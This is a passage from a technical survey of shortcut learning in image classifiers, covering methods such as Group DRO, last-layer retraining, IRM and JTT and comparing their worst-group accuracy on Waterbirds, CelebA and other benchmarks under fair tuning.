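For $p=0.95$, the ratio $w_{\text{bg}}/w_{\text{bird}}$ is 0.62 at $t=10$, 0.37 at $t=100$ and still 0.11 at $t=1{,}000{,}000$. The classifier gets every training image right at all of these times, but at $t=10$ it would misclassify a waterbird on land if the background signal were twice as strong as in training. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that in tasks of this kind the ratio shrinks only as $1/\ln t$, and that it shrinks more slowly when the correlation is stronger.

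Endless training would lead to the max-margin classifier, which has the shortest weight vector that still gives $ys\ge 1$ on every training image. With the four kinds of image above, that classifier ignores the background. But some real birds are harder to recognise than others. Suppose $x_{\text{bird}}$ is $\pm1$ for a clear bird and $\pm0.2$ for a faint one. Thousands of bias-aligned images will include some faint birds, while a handful of bias-conflicting images may contain only clear ones.

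A classifier that uses only the bird needs $w_{\text{bird}}=5$ to reach $ys=1$ on the faint birds. The weights $w_{\text{bird}}=5/3$ and $w_{\text{bg}}=2/3$ also reach $ys=1$, with a vector of length only 1.8, because the background increases $ys$ for the faint birds and the clear birds can outweigh a misleading background. Training therefore arrives at the shorter vector. With these weights, a faint waterbird on land scores $0.2\cdot\tfrac{5}{3}-\tfrac{2}{3}=-\tfrac{1}{3}$, so the classifier labels it a landbird.

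This is the geometric skew. In general, let $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ be the length of the shortest vector that fits all the images by the true feature alone, and $\|w_{\min}\|$ the length needed for the bias-conflicting images only. If the cue takes the values $\pm1$, Nagarajan and colleagues show that its weight in the max-margin classifier is at least

$$1-2\sqrt{\|w_{\min}\|/\|w_{\text{all}}\|}.$$

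As bias-conflicting images become rarer, the ratio under the root falls and the guaranteed reliance on the cue rises. The argument relies on the observation that fitting more images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard image collections, takes longer weight vectors. The paper suggests, but does not prove, that this happens because larger samples contain harder images.

They also tested for the effect of statistical skew in neural networks. They gave every image a copy with each value of an artificial cue, which removes both skews, and then duplicated the bias-aligned copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates are no harder than the originals, so this restored only the statistical skew, and networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the cue. In one CIFAR-10 test, even the network trained on balanced copies was not fully robust, so the two skews probably don't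 fully explain why deep networks lack robustness.

### Known groups: reweighting and subsampling

If every training image has a group label, the simplest remedy is to let each group count equally. Reweighting divides each image's loss by its group's share $\hat p_g$ of the training data:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

In the linear example, the pulls of the aligned and conflicting images on $w_{\text{bg}}$ then cancel from the first step, and the statistical skew is gone. The geometric skew remains, because weighting an image does not make its bird easier or harder to recognise. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) points out that a linear classifier flexible enough to fit every training image converges to the same max-margin solution whether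 or not the images are weighted.

They saw a similar pattern when they trained a small ResNet on CelebA with reweighting, at widths from 1 to 96. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group's test images. Once the network was wide enough to fit all the training images, that figure rose above 60%, although average error fell. They attribute this to a large network's tendency to learn the solution that requires memorising the fewest images. A network that relies on the cue has to memorise only the bias-conflicting images, which may be fewer than the images with a noisy true feature that it would otherwise have to memorise, especially when the majority group is large.

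Subsampling discards images until all groups are as small as the smallest. For Waterbirds, this leaves four groups of 56, or 224 of the 4,795 images. Subsampling removes the statistical skew and should remove most of the geometric skew too, because the formerly large groups no longer have more chances to contain hard cases. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found in their experiments that making the network larger lowered worst-group error with subsampling but raised it with reweighting. The drawback of subsampling is that it discards nearly all the training data, including many images from which the network could have learned what birds look like.

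Both methods assume that the new distribution contains the same groups in different proportions and that the few images of the rarest group represent that group well.

### Group DRO

Reweighting prepares a classifier for one particular mix of groups. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), the worst-group training of Sagawa and colleagues, prepares it for the worst mix. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average training loss in group $g$, the objective is

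$$\min_\theta\max_{g} L_g(\theta)=\min_\theta\max_{q}\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta), \qquad q_g\ge 0,\ \sum_g q_g=1.$$

The two forms are equal because the worst mix puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss. Switching abruptly from one worst group to the next makes training unstable, so the algorithm changes the weights gradually. At each step it takes an example from some group $g$, multiplies that group's weight by a factor that depends on the loss, and rescales all the weights to sum to one:

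$$q_g\leftarrow q_g\,e^{\eta_q\ell}, \qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla_\theta\ell$$

Here $\eta_q$ and $\eta_\theta$ are step sizes. With $\eta_q=0.01$, if one group's loss exceeds another's by 1, its weight relative to the other's grows by about 1% each round and doubles after roughly 70 rounds. When the losses are equal, the relative weights stop changing.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that some fixed set of weights does equally well when the loss is convex, but this need not hold for the non-convex losses of neural networks. In their counterexample with two data points, every fixed weighting gives a solution with a worst loss of 1.0, while a compromise between the points would have a worst loss of 0.6.

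Group DRO has the same weakness as reweighting when a network can fit all the training data. If the loss is close to zero in every group, the maximum group loss is too, and the objective no longer favours the true feature over memorised exceptions. With the usual settings on CelebA, ERM and Group DRO both fitted practically all the training images and had the same worst-group test accuracy, 41.1%. Sagawa and colleagues then strengthened the $\ell_2$ penalty, $\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2$, which penalises large parameters, from $\lambda=0.0001$ to 0.1, and neither network could fit every image. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% with Group DRO and fell to 37.8% with ERM.

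The penalty prevents the network from fitting every training example, and the objective determines where the errors fall. Under ERM, these errors fall in the smallest group, where they raise the average loss least. On Waterbirds, a strong penalty on its own lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%. Early stopping works in much the same way, because training ends before the network has memorised the exceptions.

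A further correction accounts for small groups generalising less well. It adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the number of images in the group and $C$ is a constant to tune. In Waterbirds, this adds about $0.13C$ to the loss of the smallest group, which has 56 images, and about $0.017C$ to that of the largest, which has 3,498. Training then has to push the loss of the small groups lower than that of the large ones. Nagarajan and colleagues propose a similar but untested remedy for geometric skew, in which the classifier must separate the bias-conflicting images by a wider margin. If $C$ is too large, the small groups improve at the expense of the large ones.

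The gains carry over only if the new distribution is some mixture of the groups defined in advance, and it is easy to miss a group. In one experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues, nearly all the training photographs of cats and dogs had a bluish tint and about 20 were greenish, with no link between tint and animal. Accuracy on greenish photographs still dropped by at least 20 points. Someone looking only for cues that correlate with the label would have had no reason to define groups by tint.

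### Retraining only the last layer

A deep network first turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, its features, and a last linear layer then turns these into a score for each class. ERM may produce good features for both the bird and the background and go wrong only in how the last layer weighs them. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), introduced by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, relies on this possibility. It trains a network by ERM, discards the last layer and fits a new one on a small set $\hat D$ in which all groups are the same size:

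$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\frac{1}{|\hat D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\hat D}\ell\big(w^\top\phi(x),y\big)+\lambda\|w\|_1$$

The penalty $\|w\|_1$, the sum of the absolute weights, drives many weights to exactly zero, which helps when there are more features than images. In the main version, the balanced images come from the validation set. Kirichenko and colleagues repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the results. Reusing training images works less well, presumably because the network has already fitted them, including the exceptions. Balancing removes the statistical skew from the last layer and, like subsampling, most of the geometric skew, but it doesn't change the features.

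DFR therefore assumes that $\phi(x)$ already contains the true feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird had its usual background. The network classified only 38.4% of the worst group correctly on ordinary test images. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, it reached 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds, so it could recognise the birds. However, it had been pretrained on ImageNet, and this ability may have come from there.

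Results without pretraining were more mixed. The test images had an easy digit, 0 or 1, in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half that determined the class. When the digit matched the class in every training image, the network scored 0% on its worst group. A new last layer could still classify the harder picture with high accuracy if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck. Some networks may also lose the true feature before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore retrain on features selected from all layers and report higher worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

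### Several environments: invariant risk minimisation

Sometimes nobody has labelled the cue, but the images come from several known sources, such as hospitals or cameras. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) treats each source as an environment $e$ with its own average loss $R^e$. It looks for features $\Phi$ on which a single classifier $w$ is the best possible in every environment at once:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every } e$$

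This is hard to solve, because each condition contains a minimisation of its own. *Invariant Risk Minimization* proposes a practical version, IRMv1, which fixes the classifier at $w=1$ and penalises any environment that would prefer another value:

$$\min_\Phi\sum_e\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Colored MNIST illustrates how the penalty works. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in one training environment and 80% in the other. Under the usual logistic loss, the best score for a classifier that uses only colour is $\pm\ln(0.9/0.1)\approx\pm2.2$ in the first and $\pm\ln(0.8/0.2)\approx\pm1.4$ in the second. Any compromise between these scores could be rescaled to lower the loss in at least one environment, so the penalty is above zero. Shape agrees with the label in 75% of images in both environments, so a classifier that uses only shape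 has the same best score in each, $\pm\ln 3\approx\pm1.1$, and the penalty at that score is zero.

$\lambda$ has to be chosen carefully even in this simple case. A colour-only classifier has a total loss of about 0.85 over the two environments, compared with 1.12 for a shape-only classifier. The colour-only classifier's penalty is only about 0.015 before multiplication by $\lambda$, so it has the lower objective unless $\lambda$ exceeds roughly 20.

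Invariant risk minimization (IRM) assumes that the relation between the true feature and the label is the same in every environment, and that the spurious cue's relation to the label varies among the training environments. If colour matched the label in 90% of images in both training environments, IRM would treat colour as invariant and keep it. Random halves of one dataset don't work as environments for the same reason. Splitting the data by an arbitrary variable creates differences between environments, but it may also change the relation that should stay fixed.

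*Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM) offers weak guarantees for images. Its linear theory requires about 200 suitably different environments for a representation that reduces 100 input features to a single number. The paper's experiments suggest that two are often enough in practice, but no comparable theorem exists for neural networks. IRM also does not rebalance the data, so it counters a skew only where the cue's relationship to the label differs between environments. If a network fits every training image with almost no loss, the gradients in the penalty vanish too, whichever feature the network used.

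Features that are invariant across the training environments may not be invariant in a new one. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) found that most of the methods they tested on Colored MNIST failed in this way. On Camelyon-17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, greater invariance was associated with poorer features for the unseen hospitals. They measured invariance by whether the features have the same distribution in every environment. This differs from IRM's condition, because features can meet it even when the same values go with different labels in different environments. The Camelyon-17 result therefore does not refute IRM's principle, but the problem on Colored MNIST can affect any method that uses only the training environments.

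### Guessing the groups from a first model's mistakes

Three other methods need neither group labels nor environments for the training images. They use a first model that relies on the shortcut and treat the images it misclassifies as probably bias-conflicting.

Just Train Twice (JTT), by Evan Liu and colleagues, trains a network briefly by ERM and collects the training images that it misclassifies in a set $E$. It then trains a second network that counts those images $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times:

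$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i\notin E}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda_{\text{up}}\sum_{i\in E}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Learning from Failure (LfF), by Junhyun Nam and colleagues, trains two networks side by side and makes one of them biased on purpose. The biased network $f_B$ uses the loss $(1-p_y^{\,k})/k$, where $p_y$ is the probability it gives to the correct label and $k$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Compared with ordinary training, this multiplies each image's influence by $p_y^{\,k}$, so images that are already easy count for more and the early preference for the cue grows. The other network, $f_D$, weights each image by

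$$W(x)=\frac{\ell(f_B(x),y)}{\ell(f_B(x),y)+\ell(f_D(x),y)}.$$

A waterbird on land with a loss of 3 under $f_B$ and 1 under $f_D$ gets a weight of 0.75. A waterbird on water with losses of 0.1 and 0.9 gets a weight of 0.1.

Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), by Elliot Creager and colleagues, starts from a trained ERM model and sorts the training images into two artificial environments that make IRM's penalty for this model as large as possible. If the model relies on colour, scaling up its scores lowers the loss on images with the expected colour but raises it on the others. The penalty is therefore largest when the two groups are in separate environments. A method such as IRM or Group DRO can then use these environments as if they had been provided with the data.

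JTT and LfF act like reweighting with estimated groups. They reduce statistical skew, but geometric skew can still affect a network large enough to fit all the training data. EIIL has the strengths and weaknesses of whatever method follows it.

All three methods assume that the first model's errors come from the shortcut. On Colored MNIST, a first model that follows colour misclassifies the 15% of training images with the unexpected colour, which are the right ones to emphasise. A first model that followed shape would instead misclassify the 25% with flipped labels, and emphasising those would make shape less useful and push the second network towards colour. Ordinary labelling errors cause a milder form of this problem, because a first model that predicts the true class of a mislabelled image is counted as wrong, and the second network then gives that image extra weight.

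The methods also still depend on some group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues note that methods of this type use a validation set with many minority images to choose settings such as $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ or the length of the first training run. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* finds that tuning becomes unreliable when minority images are scarce in the validation set too. The study also tested whether group labels could be recovered automatically by clustering heatmaps of the pixels that influenced each prediction, but this worked poorly for complex features and very small groups.

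### Penalties that remove the wrong feature

Group DRO combines a weight penalty with knowledge of the groups. A penalty alone may shrink the true feature as well as the shortcut. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) examined this in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* for a linear layer whose inputs are known causes of the label, unidentified causes, and shortcuts. Their L1 and L2 penalties apply to both the unidentified causes and the shortcuts, because nobody can tell the two apart in advance.

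Suppose the label depends on $u_1+u_2$, the sum of two unidentified causes, and a shortcut $s$ equals $u_1+u_2$ in the training data. The prediction $a(u_1+u_2)+bs$ is then perfect on that data whenever $a+b=1$. An L1 penalty is $2|a|+|b|$, which is 2 if the model uses only the causes and 1 if it uses only the shortcut, so minimizing it puts all the weight on the shortcut. An L2 penalty is $2a^2+b^2$, which is smallest at $a=1/3$ and $b=2/3$. Each cause then gets a third of its correct weight, and the shortcut gets twice as much weight as either cause.

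Hong and colleagues simulated data in which the shortcut correlated with unidentified causes, and found that L1 put all the weight on the shortcut while L2 spread it over both. They also offer a proof that L2 cannot increase the shortcut's weight, but in the same simulation L2 increased the model's dependence on the shortcut. The simulation is the safer guide because, with correlated inputs, an L2 penalty shortens the weight vector as a whole, but individual weights can still grow.

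The penalties worked in the linear simulations when the shortcut correlated only with known causes and, at a suitable strength, on Hong and colleagues' version of Colored MNIST. On a collection of sentence pairs, penalties strong enough to suppress the shortcut also reduced accuracy. One method succeeded in all the linear simulations by penalising each input in inverse proportion to its estimated causal effect on the label. But Hong and colleagues had set the shortcut's effect to 0.001 and every other input's to 1, which effectively identified the shortcut in advance.

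### When no training image breaks the correlation

That success points to a general limit. Suppose every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird on land. One person might have labelled the images by bird and another by habitat, and their labels would be identical. Any training method would therefore return the same classifier $f$ for both. On a test image where bird and background disagree, its answer is right for one person and wrong for the other, so over all such images

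$$\text{Acc}_{\text{bird}}(f)+\text{Acc}_{\text{habitat}}(f)=1.$$

No loss function or architecture can raise both accuracies above 50%. A method may happen to produce a classifier that relies on the bird, but the training data contain no evidence that this is the correct choice.

Having some bias-conflicting images helps, because they show which rule fits the labels better. They don't identify the shortcut, because the better-fitting rule uses the true feature (the bird) in Waterbirds but the shortcut (colour) in Colored MNIST. JTT and LfF in effect assume that a network learns the spurious feature first, which holds for both datasets but would be wrong wherever the true feature is easier to learn. The information needed to identify the shortcut has to come from outside the images and their class labels, for example from group labels, environments or balanced validation sets.

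With a complete correlation, most of these sources dry up.

| Method | What happens if no training image breaks the correlation |
|---|---|
| Reweighting, subsampling | The missing groups contain no images to weight or keep |
| Group DRO | The missing groups have no training loss, so the maximum leaves them out |
| IRM | The cue predicts the label perfectly in every environment and counts as invariant |
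| JTT, LfF, EIIL | A first model that follows the cue makes no mistakes that reveal it |
| DFR | It can work if balanced images come from elsewhere and the features include the true one |

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, accept that the training data cannot settle the matter and train several classifiers that generalise differently. In the simplest case, ACE trains a network with two outputs, and both must fit the labelled images. It also needs unlabelled images from the new distribution. Among these it finds the $k$ images that the first output is most likely to call 0 and the second 1, a set $T_{01}$, and pushes the two outputs further apart on them:

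$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in T_{01}}\big[\ell(0\mid x_i,\theta_1)+\ell(1\mid x_i,\theta_2)\big]$$

A matching term covers the case where the two outputs disagree in the opposite way. Ideally, one output comes to depend on the bird and the other on the background. A person then labels a few of the new images to decide which output to use.

$k$ depends on an assumed minimum share of new images on which bird and background disagree. With 1,000 unlabelled images and a minimum of 10%, ACE would by default pick 50 images for each kind of disagreement. Two earlier methods make stronger assumptions. DivDis works best if the two features are independent in the new data, and D-BAT works best if they always disagree. In tests on six datasets with complete correlations, ACE with an assumed minimum of 50% did better than both when the features disagreed on at least half of the images, but did poorly when they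 disagreed on fewer. With a minimum of 10%, it did best when they disagreed on a tenth of the images, and lost accuracy as that share rose.

These comparisons used the true test labels to match each output to a feature, so they measure whether ACE produced a classifier for the intended feature, not whether someone with a few labels would have picked it. If the outputs have separated bird from background cleanly, a single correctly labelled waterbird on land is enough to choose between them. But Daniels and colleagues warn that the two outputs may learn to disagree about something unrelated to either feature, and then choosing either one doesn't help.

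## How much do debiasing methods gain under a fair comparison?

Papers on debiasing methods report large gains on the two standard datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared their method, NSF, with seven others. On CelebA, NSF raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% with ordinary training (ERM) to 84.3%, while average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 88.7%. In *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached 89.1% worst-group accuracy and 90.8% average accuracy with a successor called CHORD. The table gives scores from the 2026 comparison, all for a ResNet-50.

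| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 72.6% | 97.3% | 47.2% | 95.6% |
| JTT | Validation | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| NSF | None | 91.1% | 95.7% | 84.3% | 88.7% |
| CHORD | None | 93.1% | 95.5% | 89.1% | 90.8% |
| DFR | Validation | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |

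NSF and CHORD both start from a network trained by ERM and compare each image's features with the average features of each class. An image that is closer to another class's average than to its own is probably bias-conflicting. NSF rescales the features to shrink the difference between these images and the rest of their class, then retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from the two groups. CHORD also draws candidates from the features of six other pretrained networks.

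### What the gain costs

NSF's loss in average accuracy on CelebA affects far more people than its gain for the worst group, although the loss is much smaller in percentage points. About 170 of the 19,962 test photographs show blond men, the worst group, if they are as rare there as in training. NSF got at least 63 more of these right than ERM did, but made nearly 1,400 more mistakes in total. Its average accuracy would overtake ERM's only if blond men made up about 16% of the photographs and the other groups kept their relative sizes. Someone who cares about equal treatment may still prefer NSF despite its extra errors on ordinary data.

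The loss in average accuracy varies with the network and the training procedure. With a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) in place of the ResNet, CHORD raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 39.7% to 87.4% and lowered average accuracy by 3 points. On Waterbirds, the same network's average accuracy rose from 92.9% to 96.6%, but this is not an in-distribution gain if the figure is a plain average over the balanced test set.

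*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) uses ERM with the two classes balanced as its baseline, which scored 81.2% on the worst group of Waterbirds and 98.0% on average. Balancing the four groups instead raised the worst-group score by almost nine points, to 90.0%, and the average slightly, to 98.2%.

The paper's own method, TCSL-CS, needs no group labels. It first trains a network that exaggerates the shortcut, then a second network that learns what the first one missed. The two networks' losses give separate estimates of how hard the background and the bird are in each image. TCSL-CS uses these estimates to choose about 480 of the 4,795 training images. An ordinary network trained on them reached 91.9% accuracy on the worst group and 92.8% on average. Training on a random selection of the same size, balanced using group labels,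 did slightly better on both (92.7% and 93.7%).

### Why small leads mean little

CHORD leads DFR by 0.2 points on the worst group of Waterbirds. If that group is one of the two groups of waterbirds, each with about 640 test images, the lead amounts to one or two birds. On CelebA, CHORD's lead over Group DRO is less than one photograph. With $n$ test images and an accuracy of $p$, the standard error is

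$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is about 1 point for Waterbirds and 2.4 points for blond men in CelebA. Methods tested on the same images share part of this error, so their differences are somewhat more reliable than the single scores, but not reliable enough to rank methods that differ by a fraction of a point. The standard deviation of 0.5 points that Li and colleagues give for CHORD on CelebA covers only repeated training of the last layer.

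Published scores for the same method also vary. For Group DRO on Waterbirds, *SAGE* (2026) lists 89.9% worst-group accuracy and *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists 90.6%, against 91.4% in the table above. The ERM baseline varies much more, from 60.0% in the original work by Sagawa and colleagues to 72.6% in the table and 81.2% with balanced classes. A method that reaches 91.4% therefore gains about 31, 19 or 10 points, depending on the baseline.

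*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports an even wider range for ERM's worst-group accuracy, from 20% to 84% depending on the setting. Its experiments refit only the last layer on features from a deliberately simple training setup, so its scores are not directly comparable with the others. The main analysis leaves out 33 of 200 runs because their worst-group accuracy fell below a set threshold, but an appendix includes them.

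Authors disagree on which methods use group labels. Li and colleagues list JTT as using none in their 2025 table, but in 2026 they list it as using group labels for the validation images. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) lists both JTT and EIIL as needing group labels for the validation images, while Fazla and Hashemi list EIIL as needing none.

The validation images can help even without labels. NSF and CHORD fit their corrections on the validation set, which is balanced in Waterbirds, so some of their gain there may come from the additional bias-conflicting images. This is less of a concern for CelebA, whose validation set is not balanced. But CHORD's advantage over NSF on CelebA depends on the six additional networks. Without them, CHORD's worst-group accuracy was 84.3%, and when random candidates replaced the networks' candidates, it was 75.3%.

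### Equal tuning for every method

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced the benchmark DomainBed in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), an influential attempt to compare methods under equal conditions. DomainBed covers seven datasets with several environments each, and tests a classifier on an environment that was absent from training. They tuned ERM as carefully as the specialised methods, such as IRM and Group DRO, and no method beat it by more than about one point on average. Many earlier gains had come from comparing a well-tuned new method with a poorly tuned baseline. However, DomainBed does not settle how much debiasing methods gain, because most of its datasets have no dominant shortcut that reverses in the test environment.

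In *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, Robik Shrestha, Kushal Kafle and Christopher Kanan made a similar comparison for shortcuts. They tested seven methods, using the same network for all of them on each dataset, and searched for the best settings for each method. They measured mean accuracy over all groups.

| Method | Told the cue in training? | CelebA | Biased MNIST |
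|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 80.3% | 42.0% |
| Reweighting | Yes | 87.4% | 30.1% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 88.5% | 27.2% |
| RUBi | Yes | 87.2% | 38.9% |
| Learning Not to Learn | Yes | 79.2% | 40.6% |
| IRMv1 | Yes | 79.8% | 38.7% |
| Learning from Failure (LfF) | No | 77.8% | 56.6% |
| Spectral Decoupling | No | 88.6% | 41.3% |

RUBi gives more weight to images whose label is hard to guess from the cue alone. Learning Not to Learn penalises features that reveal the cue, and Spectral Decoupling penalises large outputs. On CelebA, four of the seven methods gained 7 to 8 points over ERM, and the other three fell below it. On Biased MNIST, which has several cues at once, only LfF beat ERM, although it came last on CelebA. Each CelebA score comes from a single run, so a difference of about a point is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

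The CelebA gains again involved a trade-off, since accuracy rose for blond people but fell for people with other hair colours. Shrestha and colleagues also failed to reproduce the published LfF results. With its bias-amplifying constant at the default of 0.7, LfF classified 86% of the rarest group correctly but did poorly on the others. A setting of 0.1 gave the best mean accuracy.

*Change is Hard* extends the comparison to 20 methods and 12 datasets, nine of images and three of text, with more than 10,000 trained models. It tries 16 random combinations of settings for each method, then reruns the best one three times with different random seeds. The main results assume that group labels are unavailable in both training and validation. Methods that normally use group labels use class labels instead, so Group DRO, for example, minimises the loss of the worst class. The table shows worst-group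 accuracy for some of the methods.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | ImageNet backgrounds | NICO++ | Mean of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 57.6% | 76.8% | 35.0% | 59.9% |
| Group DRO, by class | 73.1% | 68.3% | 76.4% | 31.1% | 64.5% |
| Resampling by class | 70.0% | 74.1% | 77.7% | 30.6% | 64.3% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 48.3% | 77.0% | 30.6% | 60.1% |
| LfF | 75.0% | 53.0% | 70.1% | 28.8% | 52.9% |
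| CRT | 76.3% | 69.6% | 78.2% | 33.3% | 66.1% |
| DFR | 89.0% | 73.7% | 74.4% | 38.0% | 66.2% |

JTT's results change the most. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, it gained 14 points over ERM on Waterbirds and 34 on CelebA, but here it gained 2 points on Waterbirds and lost 9 on CelebA. Its published gains evidently depend on group labels in the validation set.

The best methods still gained about six points on average. CRT and DFR both refit the last layer on balanced data, but DFR leads CRT by almost 13 points on Waterbirds and by only 4 on CelebA. If DFR used validation images here, as its main version does, the balanced backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set would explain much of the difference.

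The gains also depend on the type of shift. Balancing the data used to train the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets where the main problem was a spurious correlation and by 11.9 points where it was a rare class. It made no difference where some values of the cue were rare, and it lowered accuracy by 0.4 points where the test set contained values absent from training. Balancing the data used to learn the features helped only where some values were rare, by 1.1 points. ERM therefore learns good enough features for some shifts but not all.

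Worst-group accuracy is an incomplete measure. Across the models in *Change is Hard*, those with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of images assigned to a class that belong to it. Suppose 15% of people are blond. A classifier that finds 80% of them and wrongly calls 2% of the others blond has a precision of 88% for "blond". One that finds 93% but wrongly calls 8% of the others blond has a precision of only 67%. In medical screening, the second kind of classifier would send many more healthy patients for further tests.

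VB-Mitigator (2025), an open-source framework, makes such comparisons easier to repeat by putting 12 debiasing methods into one codebase. Researchers must still define the groups used in training, and their choice affects the results. Alloula and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, trained the same methods with coarse, fine, intersecting and noisy groups. Some groupings gave worse results than no debiasing. In some cases, training with a different set of groups was the best way to reduce differences in results between the groups in one set.

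Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in recordings of emotional speech. On the worst group defined by race and emotion, Group DRO scored 57.9% when trained with race labels and 62.3% when trained with sex labels, while ERM scored 61.5%. These are single runs without tuning, so the exact order may not hold, but they provide no evidence that training with an attribute's labels is enough to protect the groups it defines.

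### Choosing the final model

Each of these methods needs a model selection rule to choose its settings and when to stop training. The most realistic rule picks the model with the highest average accuracy on ordinary validation images, which tends to favour models that rely on the shortcut. A second rule picks the model with the highest worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels for the validation images and enough images in every group. A third rule selects on images from the test distribution, which reveals the direction of the shift in advance.

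In practice, the second and third rules can overlap, as they do for anyone who tunes on the balanced validation set of Waterbirds.

*Change is Hard* compares rules for when to stop training with an ideal rule that stops at the best worst-group accuracy. Relative to that ideal, stopping at the highest average accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 18.6 points on CelebA and 15.0 on average over six datasets. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels, lowered it by 5.0 points on CelebA and 1.8 on average. A poor stopping rule can therefore eliminate the whole gain from most debiasing methods.

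How well the worst-class rule works probably depends on the dataset. In CelebA, blond people are the smaller class, and the typical mistake is to call a blond man "not blond", so the rule penalizes that mistake. It would not help if the shortcut were equally strong in both classes, because a classifier that used only the shortcut would then do well on both.

Shrestha and colleagues tested how much the result changes when the validation images have the wrong mix of groups. They trained nine models per method and selected among them with

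$$\text{Acc}(\beta)=\frac{\sum_g p_g^{\beta}\,\text{Acc}_g}{\sum_g p_g^{\beta}},$$

where $p_g$ is the share of group $g$ in the training data. With $\beta=1$, the groups count as in training, and with $\beta=0$ they count equally. At $\beta=-1$, the blond men in CelebA would have about 91% of the weight, and at $\beta=2$ about 0.02%.

As $\beta$ went from −1 to 2, accuracy on blond men varied most for reweighting, Group DRO and RUBi, three of the methods that did well on CelebA. It varied least for IRMv1 and Learning Not to Learn, but these did not improve on ERM. A practitioner who does not know the future mix of groups can therefore expect less from the successful methods than their best scores suggest.

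### Two validation images per minority group

Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender made the conditions much harder in their *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. For four of their five datasets, they allowed only 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the cue agreed with the label in 98% of images, so each of the two minority groups had eight training images and two validation images. In the asymmetric version, the cue was evenly split in one class and almost constant in the other, so there was only one such group.

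In Squares, an artificial dataset, the network judges the brightness of a small square, and the cue is the brightness of the background. In Smiling, which uses CelebA faces, the cue is the opacity of an added watermark. In Blond, the cue is gender, as usual. The Camelyon17 images show tissue from two hospitals and have a different colour cast for each. Follicles contains 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, whose size is a natural cue to their stage of growth. Delzer and Bender left Follicles unaltered and used 80% of it for training and 10% each for validation and testing.

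On symmetric Squares, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch by ERM and selected for the highest average validation accuracy scored 97.5% in validation but 51.1% on a balanced test set. It had therefore learned almost nothing except the background.

Delzer and Bender then tried to repair the same trained network with five methods. These included DFR, Group DRO and two methods that estimate the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the cue. P-ClArC removes that direction from the features, and RR-ClArC penalises the network for reacting to it.

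The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), creates the missing images. A generative model edits each picture just enough to change the trained network's prediction. A teacher, meant to be a human expert, then decides whether the true class has changed. If a face still isn't smiling but the watermark has become bolder, the network has responded to the watermark. CFKD adds this edited picture to the training data with its original label, which helps to fill a minority group. If the person is smiling after the edit, CFKD discards the picture. Finally, CFKD retrains the network's last layer on the enlarged dataset.

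To choose the best moment to stop, CFKD uses feedback accuracy instead of group labels:

$$\text{feedback accuracy}=\frac{\text{edits that changed the true class}}{\text{all edits}}$$

Because the teacher supplies information from outside the training data, CFKD can in principle work even if a minority group is completely empty.

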